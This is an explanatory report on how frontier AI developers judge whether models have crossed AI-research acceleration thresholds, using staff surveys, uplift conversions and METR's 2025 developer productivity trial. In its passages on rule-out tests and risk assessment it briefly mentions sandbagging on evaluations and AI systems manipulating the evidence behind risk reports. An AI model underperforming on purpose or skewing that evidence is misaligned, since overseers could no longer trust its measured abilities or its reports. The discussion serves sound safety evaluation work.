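# Staff surveys and productivity trials as evidence for AI research thresholds

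## What the thresholds ask and why task tests stopped answering

An AI research threshold is a level of ability to automate or accelerate AI research at which an AI developer has said it will add safeguards or make a fuller case for safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such thresholds in their published safety policies. To decide whether a model has reached one, a company has to judge how much the model contributes to its research. Companies used to base much of that judgement on test scores. By 2026 they relied on softer evidence: surveys of their own staff, counts of AI-written code, and the rate at which new models improve on old ones. Randomized trials, in which researchers time programmers with and without AI, are the main check on what those staff report.

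Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, that version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on frameworks of this kind. Anthropic's current version is looser. The company now lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

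### Why faster research counts as a danger

Most of the dangers in these policies are concrete, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. AI research harms nobody directly, but the worry is that it could speed up development faster than safety work can keep up. If a safety team needs six months to understand a new kind of failure and a new generation of models arrives every six months, the team is one generation behind. If AI assistance doubles the pace of development but doesn't help the safety team, the team is two generations behind, and the gap keeps growing if each generation speeds up the next.

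OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns, roughly, that new capabilities and risks could appear too quickly for the company's existing oversight to catch, including risks to human control of the system itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that faster AI research alone could very quickly bring on all the other threats it tracks, such as those in weapons development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's periodic assessment of catastrophic risk from all its models together, describes two ways this could go wrong. If people stay in control of the faster research, it could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the AI systems doing the research have dangerous goals of their own, they could start the catastrophe themselves.

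Theft is another concern, because a stolen model that is good at AI research would help the thief build stronger ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore ties its research thresholds to the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Once AI systems do much of a company's research, they probably also do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and Anthropic recommends that developers at that point consider whether the systems have manipulated the key evidence.

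Any of these companies that reached the threshold would have done so deliberately. The first of the three main goals in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) includes building an automated AI researcher and finding ways for people to remain part of the loop in which AI improves AI.

### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, covers automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security, but for now the company assesses only AI research. A model can meet the threshold in two ways. One is substitution: Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is what it calls "dramatic acceleration", and this has several parts:

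- Anthropic observes, or expects, double the rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI.
- The doubling holds against both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
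- If the trend continued, still greater acceleration would seem likely.

Anthropic's third condition is met if AI assistance could plausibly explain most of the speed-up, even without proof that AI caused it. A company that claims to be below the threshold despite a doubling therefore has to show that this explanation is implausible.

Anthropic also defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the baseline would give in two. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double pace would need a gain of about 81 times, not 18. The company warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different, because doubling an input to research need not double the rate of progress.

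OpenAI has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what they could do in 2024. The Critical level is full automation of AI research. Its leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and its lagging indicator is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its model o1 to its model o3 in four weeks, which implies a normal interval of about twenty weeks. Models at the High level require stronger security controls. At Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

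This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* placed the model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a separate category. The framework may soon be replaced. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise it because upcoming models needed a broader approach.

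Google DeepMind works under Google's framework, whose current version dates from April 17, 2026 and sets an acceleration level and an automation level. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to accelerate AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, and Google recommends the third for acceleration and the fourth for automation. At either level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways.

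The thresholds differ more than their similar wording suggests. For pace, Anthropic's figure is a factor of two, OpenAI's at the Critical level is a factor of five, and Google gives no number for "substantially". "Any team" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means every team, which would set a bar close to Anthropic's entire research staff, but a reader could take it to mean a single team somewhere in the company, which is a much lower bar. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's even if the companies agreed about what it can do.

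### Rule-out tests and how they ran out

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a given "AI Safety Level". It relied heavily on what it called rule-out evaluations. These use a task that is much easier than the full job and that any system above the threshold could certainly do, so a model that fails it is below the threshold. As long as the model keeps failing tasks that a competent researcher can finish in a day, evaluators don't need to measure research ability as a whole or define it very precisely.

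Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the test drew out the model's full ability. Poor instructions, missing tools or too little computing time can all make a capable model look weak. So can sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research category and says that when it occurs, testers should either find a method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's true score.

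The larger weakness is that passing an easy task shows very little, even though failing it shows that a model cannot do the hard job. Every researcher at Anthropic can presumably write a working program, but so can many people whom Anthropic would never hire as researchers. Once a model passes all the tests, which evaluators call saturation, the tests no longer support a claim that it is below the threshold, but they do not establish that it is above the threshold either.

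That was roughly the situation in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to report its tests and safety judgements, includes a table of results on research-like tasks. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. Anthropic had set a bar of a 300x speed-up, which it took to represent 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview reached 399x. Under the old reasoning, this result removes one reason for reassurance. It does not show that the model could replace a research staff, because optimizing a kernel has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can calculate. Much research has neither, so somebody has to choose the question and notice when a good-looking result is wrong.

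Anthropic concluded that the model remained below the threshold, and says it did not use the table to decide this. It wrote that the model saturates many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests, and that the remaining methods are more uncertain. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said in the *Risk Report* that it hoped to develop new ways of assessing research ability as the current ones saturated.

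Harder tests would help somewhat, but a task that takes a skilled person a month also takes a month to calibrate against skilled people, and scores on longer, more open-ended tasks depend more on somebody's opinion. Task tests also measure what a model can do alone, while several of the thresholds concern what happens to a company that uses it. One concerns whether Google's AI progress has accelerated from historical rates, and OpenAI's High level depends on how much its researchers gain from a model relative to 2024. Both questions would remain open even with a perfect, unsaturated test of research skill.

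### The evidence that took their place

For AI research thresholds, Google allows evidence about its own acceleration to count alongside tests, because it does not expect any outside group to put in significantly more effort than it does itself. With misuse, by contrast, testers have to be conservative because an attacker may work harder than they do to get dangerous help out of a model. Google's argument is sensible, but evidence of acceleration comes late, since a company can only observe an acceleration that has already begun, and staff may need months to learn what a new model is good for.

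Threshold assessments now rely mainly on four kinds of evidence. In a productivity trial, researchers set people real tasks, with or without AI, and measure how long they take. In staff surveys, employees estimate how much more they get done with AI, or say whether a model could do a junior colleague's job. Company records include the share of code that AI writes and the amount of work each engineer completes. To measure capability trends, researchers combine many test scores into one index and track it from model to model to see whether improvement is speeding up. Anthropic used two of these kinds of evidence for Mythos Preview and acknowledges the weaknesses of both. It calls trends very noisy and backward-looking, and reports from internal users subjective and not necessarily reliable.

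Trials address the narrowest of the four questions, but only they use randomization to build in a comparison with work done without AI. If programmers decide when to use AI, they will tend to use it where they expect it to help, perhaps on routine jobs that would have gone quickly anyway. Comparing those jobs with the rest then mixes the effect of the tool with the difference between the jobs. In a randomized trial, something like a coin toss decides whether AI is allowed for each task or person. The two groups then differ only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the number of tasks grows.

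A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected an estimate. Suppose a trial finds that tasks take 10% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% less to 15% more. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true average effect. Because this interval includes zero, the trial doesn't establish whether AI speeds up or slows down the work. But it is evidence against an effect as large as halving task time, which lies well outside the interval. The interval accounts only for errors due to chance. If the most enthusiastic AI users refuse to take part, for instance, the estimate can be far off for programmers in general without the interval being any wider.

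Trials usually report a change in time, whereas staff and companies tend to talk about speed. The speed factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. For tasks that take 19% longer with AI, it is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x. For tasks that take 18% less time, it is 1 ÷ 0.82, or 1.22x. The two scales are close for small changes but diverge quickly for larger ones. Taking 50% less time is 2x, 75% less is 4x and 90% less is 10x. The interval in the example above, from 30% less time to 15% more, becomes 1.43x to 0.87x.

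Averaging task times and averaging speed-ups can give opposite results. Suppose two tasks each take an hour without AI, but with AI one takes half an hour and the other takes two hours. The average time rises by 25%, but the speed factors are 2x and 0.5x, which average to 1.25x and look like a 25% speed-up. Averaging the logarithms of the factors avoids this contradiction and gives 1x, or no change, for these two tasks.

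## How a faster researcher translates into faster AI progress

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, its technical staff estimated in a survey that they were about 4x as productive with the model as they would be with no AI at all. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and despite the 4x figure, it put its progress multiplier (the pace with AI assistance divided by the pace without it) below 2x. It estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. Whether Anthropic is right depends partly on what the 4x measures and partly on how much other research inputs, above all computing power, limit the gains from faster researchers.

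### What 4x could mean

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the survey in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He complained, among other things, that outsiders could not tell what Anthropic meant by "productivity uplift", since the term can refer to several quantities.

He most wants to know Anthropic's serial labour acceleration. Suppose Anthropic could make all its employees work faster at everything they do, including meetings and thinking, but only by giving up AI assistance. Its serial labour acceleration is the speed-up at which it would be indifferent between the two. At 4x, the AI tools would be as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in one.

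Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the company would have to be to make up for losing AI, if the newcomers were as skilled and well informed as the current staff. A given multiple speeds up research much less than the same multiple of serial acceleration, because large teams have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. For example, if a team's speed grew with the square root of its size, four times the staff would be equivalent to only a 2x serial acceleration, and matching 4x would take 16 times the staff.

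A survey respondent might instead think about how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That is easier to picture, but it takes the choice of tasks for granted, and people choose some tasks because AI makes them quick.

Companies can also track the share of work that AI does, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes for AI research and development. If AI does 90% of the work, people won't necessarily go ten times as fast. They may spend much of their time learning enough about a project to instruct the AI, and the 90% may include a lot of work that nobody would otherwise have done. Greenblatt thinks that, depending on how the share is counted, 90% could be far less useful than a 10x serial acceleration.

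His own guess for Anthropic with Mythos Preview was a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55x, which he held with low confidence.

### Why speed can overstate value

The value gain is how much more valuable a person's whole output is with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they do. It can be much smaller than the gain in speed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. METR assumes that the value of the engineer's output is the square root of documents times pull requests, so a pile of one is worth little without the other, and the best plan is to spend half the time on each. In an eight-hour day the engineer used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and now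 produces 4 of each. There are three ways to state the gain:

- The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours, a speed factor of 1.67x.
- The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours without AI, a speed factor of 3x.
- The value of a day's work has gone from √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, a gain of 2.24x.

An engineer asked how long this week's work would have taken without AI could truthfully answer "three times as long", even though the output is only 2.24 times as valuable as what the engineer would have produced in a week without AI.

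The value gain here falls between the two speed factors. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that it always does under certain conditions, mainly that people divide their time to get the most value and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. With AI, the engineer could do 1.67 times as much of the old mix, so the best available day must be at least 1.67 times as valuable. Without AI, the engineer could have done a third of the new mix in a day but chose not to, so the new day can be worth at most three times the old one. People may misjudge where AI helps them, and METR warns that the order could then reverse.

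The gap between the speed factor and the value gain has no upper limit. The worst cases are what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick, such as an academic building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes 4 hours of a 40-hour week and AI has no effect on the other 36, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, which is a speed factor of 3.9x. But the academic never thought a website was worth 120 hours of work. It may be worth little more than the 4 hours it took, in which case the value gain is close to zero.

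In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median speed gain was 3x, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected an even larger gap. These self-reports may all be too high, but they suggest that the wording of a question can greatly change the answer. Speed can also understate value if AI lets people do more important work than before.

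It isn't clear how much of this applies to Anthropic's 4x estimate. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff estimated their output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. If respondents kept to that, their estimates would exclude many Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4x.

### Amdahl's law

AI can also speed up one activity enormously without doing much for the whole job. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when the mix of work stays the same. If AI speeds up a share p of the original working time by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

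1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding 8x faster. The whole job speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.78x. If AI made coding 100x faster, the figure would be 1.98x, and it can never pass 2x, because the other half of the job takes as long as before. To speed up the whole job by 4x, AI has to help with more than three quarters of the original working time. If it helps with 90%, it has to make that part 6x faster.

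As AI speeds up one activity, the others take up a larger share of the total time. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup for a researcher's old mix of tasks. For METR's engineer, who spent half the day on work that AI made 5x faster, that is 1.67x. The gain in value will be higher if researchers move their time to where it does the most good. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tries to allow for this (Kwa 2026). Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged about 8x as much code per day as in earlier years, and assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Under the simplest economic model, the value of research rises with the square root of the amount of code, so 8x the code makes a researcher √8 ≈ 2.83x as productive.

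That figure barely changes if code and other work substitute for each other somewhat better or worse than the simple model assumes, and Kwa gets 2.6x to 3.1x across a wide range of assumptions. Code and other work cannot be strict complements, which are needed in a fixed ratio. Researchers who stopped coding entirely could at most double their other work, so with a fixed ratio they would have no use for more than double the code. These estimates treat a line of AI-written code as equal to a line of human-written code, which is doubtful. After adjusting for this, Kwa settles on about 2.5x, well above Greenblatt's 1.55x.

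### From labour to the pace of progress

Greenblatt also offers a way to get from serial labour acceleration to a progress multiplier. If a company's staff worked twice as fast and had twice the computing power for experiments, research should go twice as fast. If only the staff speed up, the gain will be smaller. Greenblatt models this as

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where each quantity is a multiple of its level without AI. The exponent on labour is an elasticity: 1% more labour gives about 0.55% more research progress. With 4x labour and the same computing power, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15x, as fast.

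"Research" here means work on better algorithms. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and faster staff don't speed up that part. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so a 2.15x speedup in algorithms research makes the overall pace ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75x.

An example shows why the two parts average out this way. If training compute triples in a year and algorithms become nine times as efficient, that year's progress amounts to three triplings, two of them from algorithms. If algorithmic research then goes twice as fast, algorithms contribute four triplings a year, while compute still contributes one. The total rises from three triplings a year to five, so overall progress is 1.67 times as fast.

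To double overall AI progress, research has to go 2.5x as fast, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2, and that takes 2.5^(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 5.3x labour. Kwa gets 3.5x from the same exponents because that calculation leaves out training compute and measures only research progress. Anthropic defines its threshold in terms of overall AI capabilities, so 5.3x is the better match. For OpenAI's Critical level, a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, the same formula gives about 34x. Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55x labour speeds up overall progress by only about 18%.

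Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The same 4x labour gain raises overall progress by only about 1.3x if the exponent is 0.3, but by about 2.1x, more than a doubling, if it is 0.7. So people who agreed that Anthropic's staff were working 4x faster could still disagree about whether the company had crossed its threshold.

### Anthropic's "order of magnitude"

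Anthropic did not publish the elasticity behind its estimate, but its figures imply one. If 40x uplift, ten times the 4x figure, doubles the pace of progress, then the elasticity e of overall progress to uplift satisfies 40^e = 2, so e is ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19. With that elasticity, 4x uplift speeds up progress by about 1.3x. The same calculation on Greenblatt's central figures gives ln 2 ÷ ln 5.3, or about 0.42, more than twice as high.

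Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's claim and thought 40x labour would bring much more than a doubling. His formula gives about 5.4x, though he trusts it only for labour increases below about 30x. He also mentions the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As he understands that model, a doubling takes about 8x labour, which implies an overall elasticity of one third.

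The table puts these figures on a common scale, by working out which labour exponent in Greenblatt's model would produce each one.

| Source | Labour exponent | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, high | 0.70 | 2.1x | 3.7x |
| Greenblatt, central | 0.55 | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt reads it | 0.44 | 1.6x | 8x |
| Greenblatt, low | 0.30 | 1.3x | 21x |
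| Anthropic, April 2026 | 0.25 | 1.3x | 40x |

Anthropic's figure is more extreme than the low end of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt also raises a more charitable reading, that the survey may not have measured serial labour acceleration. If staff say "4x" when the true figure is 1.55x, they might say "40x" when it is around 5x, and Anthropic's claim would then be reasonable. But it would be a claim about how employees answer surveys, and would be little evidence of how research responds to labour.

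The choice of elasticity strongly affects how soon a company should expect to reach the threshold. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project put the coding speed-up at AI companies at about 2x in mid-2026, and estimated that the part above 1x was doubling every five months. If the speed-up for all research labour followed that path, it would reach 5.3x in about 11 months, 8x in 14 months and 40x in 26 months.

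Greenblatt's model covers only the pace at a given moment and leaves out diminishing returns, the tendency for each further improvement to take more effort as researchers use up the easy ideas. Anthropic cites diminishing returns as one reason doubling productivity would not double progress. They mainly affect whether a speed-up lasts, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the two assumptions that most delayed near-complete automation were stronger diminishing returns and slower automation.

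### How much computing power holds research back

Most of the disagreement over the exponents is about experiments. Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling, so fast enough staff could push research to any speed on the same chips. That is only realistic if people can make up for scarce computing power, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments are worth running. If they mostly can't, a better formula might be

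research progress = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ compute).

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with compute as the part of the job that AI cannot speed up. With 4x labour, research goes 1.7x as fast and overall progress about 1.5x. Even with unlimited labour, research can't go faster than 1 ÷ 0.45, or 2.2x. That caps overall progress at about 1.8x, so a company in this situation could never double its overall rate of progress through AI labour alone.

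The two formulas give nearly the same result at low levels of uplift. At Greenblatt's 1.55x, one gives 1.27x research progress and the other 1.24x, a difference far too small to see in practice. We therefore can't learn much from modest uplift about whether progress hits a ceiling at higher levels.

Anthropic itself has made part of the case for a strong compute bottleneck. It pointed out in its April assessment that researchers have to test promising ideas at large scale before relying on them. It later wrote that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute, and that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources. If that is right, a researcher with ten times as many ideas will spend a lot of time waiting for the compute to test them.

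The best evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

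If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace to about 1.8x on its own. Reaching that pace takes 4.2x labour in Greenblatt's central model, which is high but conceivable. It would take about 23x with Anthropic's April elasticity, and more than 100x under the formula with a ceiling. METR's estimate, if it is roughly right, is therefore hard to reconcile with a severe compute bottleneck. The estimate is shaky, though, because the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

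Anthropic's later figures are also hard to reconcile with its April claim. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's August risk report put the central estimate of its AI-driven speed-up just below 2x. By the April conversion, that would have required nearly 40x uplift only four months after staff reported 4x. Anthropic seems more likely to have changed its view of the conversion or stopped relying on it.

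The calculations so far hold computing power for experiments fixed, but a company whose researchers speed up has an incentive to buy more. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% after accounting for the added compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute that researchers use to test ideas.

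Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experiment compute both rise to 2.5x, research goes 2.5x as fast and overall progress doubles. The labour gain alone would have raised overall progress to 1.44x, which is 44% of the increase, and the compute gain alone would have raised it to 1.34x, or 34%. The remaining 22% comes from having both at once, because each makes the other more productive. The formula doesn't determine how to divide that 22% between labour and compute.

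This matters for Anthropic's threshold, which concerns AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speedup that AI assistance causes. A doubling in which AI caused 44% of the increase could still count, since the July policy requires only that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of it. Assessors who looked for a doubling from AI labour alone would miss such a case, and could miss much larger ones. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, research would go about 5.1x as fast, although AI labour alone would barely have doubled its pace.

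## METR's early-2025 trial with experienced developers

All of these conversions start from a figure for how much faster people work with AI, and Anthropic got its figure by asking its staff. In early 2025 METR ran a trial that compared such answers with measured times. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had saved them time. The tools are long out of date, and the slowdown probably is too. The trial still matters because it measured the perception gap, the difference between the speed-up people report and the one a trial finds.

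### The developers and their tasks

The participants worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, programming forums and searches for active contributors to popular projects. Sixteen people completed the study. Their projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the average participant had worked on theirs for five years.

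Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do on their project anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The researchers asked them to break up any task that would take more than about two hours. Developers forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and for the later half of the tasks they also rated how familiar that kind of work was. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. When it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none; otherwise, they could use ordinary search engines but not generative AI. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

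The developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, and the researchers then measured how long it took. This order matters because AI can raise the output counts used in earlier field studies, such as lines of code or pull requests, without anyone getting more done. AI may write wordier code, or people may split the same work into smaller pieces.

Most participants used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. The researchers paid for subscriptions, trained everyone during a half-hour call and sent occasional tips. The developers usually used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were at or near the frontier in February and March 2025, when most of the work was done.

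Participants earned $150 an hour. Becker and colleagues decided against a bonus for each finished task because it might have led people to split up tasks or lower their standards. Hourly pay, however, could encourage people to work slowly. One commenter on *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the trial, suspected that developers had let the AI run and taken their time. Slacking would produce a slowdown only if people did more of it on tasks where they could use AI. They may have, since the screen recordings show somewhat more idle time on those tasks, but the researchers expected hourly pay to have little effect.

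The developers logged their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested but not time spent waiting for the review. Recording how long a task took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions, which is the kind of self-report the study found unreliable. On tasks that had both logs and recordings, the researchers found a slowdown of 24% using the logs and 25% using the recordings.

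### How the researchers got to 19%

On a plain comparison of averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI. Part of that was chance, because the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the flip, developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. A rough correction is 1.34 ÷ (116 ÷ 106), or about 1.22, which would be a 22% slowdown. The researchers made the correction task by task, with a regression:

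log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + ε.

"AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and "forecast" is the developer's forecast for the task without AI. The constant α sets the general level, δ captures how closely actual times followed the forecasts, and ε covers everything else that made a task quick or slow. β is the effect of AI, and because the equation is in logarithms, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so including them reduces noise without introducing bias.

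The estimated ratio was 1.19, which corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, or 0.98x to 0.72x as a speed factor. The estimate of β is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so it is narrowly statistically significant by the usual test.

Strictly, the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. In the hand-labelled recordings, developers did not prompt a model on about 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and they used AI on 3 of the 54 tasks where it was forbidden. Both would tend to make the two groups of tasks look more alike than if developers had used AI on every task in one group and on none in the other.

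The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. They read a detailed description of the study and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. Nearly all the error came from overestimating how much AI would speed up the developers.

| Source of the figure | Change in task time with AI | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
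| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more | 0.84x |

### Why the tasks took longer

Developers who are free to ignore AI should lose nothing by having it available, so Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown against the recordings, surveys, interviews and subsets of the tasks. They found evidence for five and against six, and the other ten remained unclear. The trial was too small for reliable comparisons between many subgroups, and they call this part of their analysis speculative.

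Four of the explanations with some support are reasons why AI had little to offer these people:

- They already knew the work. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. AI did better with unfamiliar things, and one developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in saving or sharing code) thought it had saved three hours.
- The projects were large and complicated. Developers complained of stray edits in parts of the code that had nothing to do with the task.
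- A lot of the relevant knowledge existed only in the developers' heads, for instance that one strange-looking line had to stay so that older data would still work.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Checking and cleaning it up took about 9% of their time on tasks where they could use AI.

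These reasons alone would suggest an effect near zero, because developers would try the tool, find it unhelpful and stop using it. The fifth explanation is that they kept using it because they thought it was helping. The perception gap may therefore have contributed to the slowdown.

Developers might also have kept using AI because it made the work more pleasant. Some said it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. The authors leave this explanation open, but it can't be complete, because developers who knowingly gave up speed for comfort would not have reported a 20% time saving.

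AI may also have slowed developers down by leading them to do more within the same task, such as adding extra tests. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they had AI, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance. If growing tasks explained the slowdown, the developers who noticed their tasks growing should have slowed down the most, but they slowed down less than the rest.

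The researchers largely ruled out some mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still had a slowdown of 24%, so an unfamiliar editor alone does not explain the result. Developers also weren't abandoning hard tasks when they couldn't use AI. They failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and the slowdown was 21% among developers who finished everything they had committed to. Twenty-seven tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so the researchers had to estimate the time for later corrections. Even when they made extreme assumptions in favour of AI, the slowdown was 14%.

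### Objections to the trial

The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) gives the most detailed statistical criticism in *Are developers finally out of a job*. He points out that developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips. If they saved the no-AI tasks for when they were fresh, the AI tasks would take longer for reasons unrelated to AI. Practice or tiredness could also carry over from one task to the next. The confidence interval relies on the tasks being independent, and the regression assumes that AI changes everyone's times by the same factor. Recht doubts that this design can measure a precise speed-up, and would have preferred to see only the average and spread of the times in each group.

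Those plain averages give the 34% figure, which would have made AI look worse. Becker and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out bias from the order in which developers did their tasks, though no developer reported choosing tasks that way. They also tried other regressions, including one that gives each developer a separate baseline, and got similar results. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an outside economist replicated the statistics from the published data.

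The small number of developers is harder to correct for. The researchers calculated the standard errors using the 246 tasks as the sample, but those tasks came from only 16 developers. The interval is therefore a better guide to how AI affected these developers than to how it would have affected another 16. Results also varied considerably between developers. The researchers estimate that AI slowed down three quarters of them, while *On METR's AI Coding RCT* reports that Quentin Anthony, who had the best result, was 38% faster with it.

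Many critics said the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor. Almost all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Emmett Shear thought that AI coding tools take a long time to master and that experience with chatbots doesn't carry over to them. His version of the argument partly persuaded Mowshowitz.

The evidence on whether inexperience with Cursor explains the slowdown is mixed. Developers who already knew Cursor had about the same slowdown as those who didn't, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. In a comment on Mowshowitz's review, someone who had advised METR on the statistics said that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at Cursor by the end. The outside experts predicted a large speed-up even though they had been told to expect less experience than the developers turned out to have. However,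 developers showed no sign of improvement only up to about 50 hours of use, and the one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. One person isn't enough to settle the question, and Becker and colleagues mention another possible reason for the result: heavy users may get worse at working without AI. A later version of the paper states that the trial provides no evidence against a speed-up for people with much more experience.

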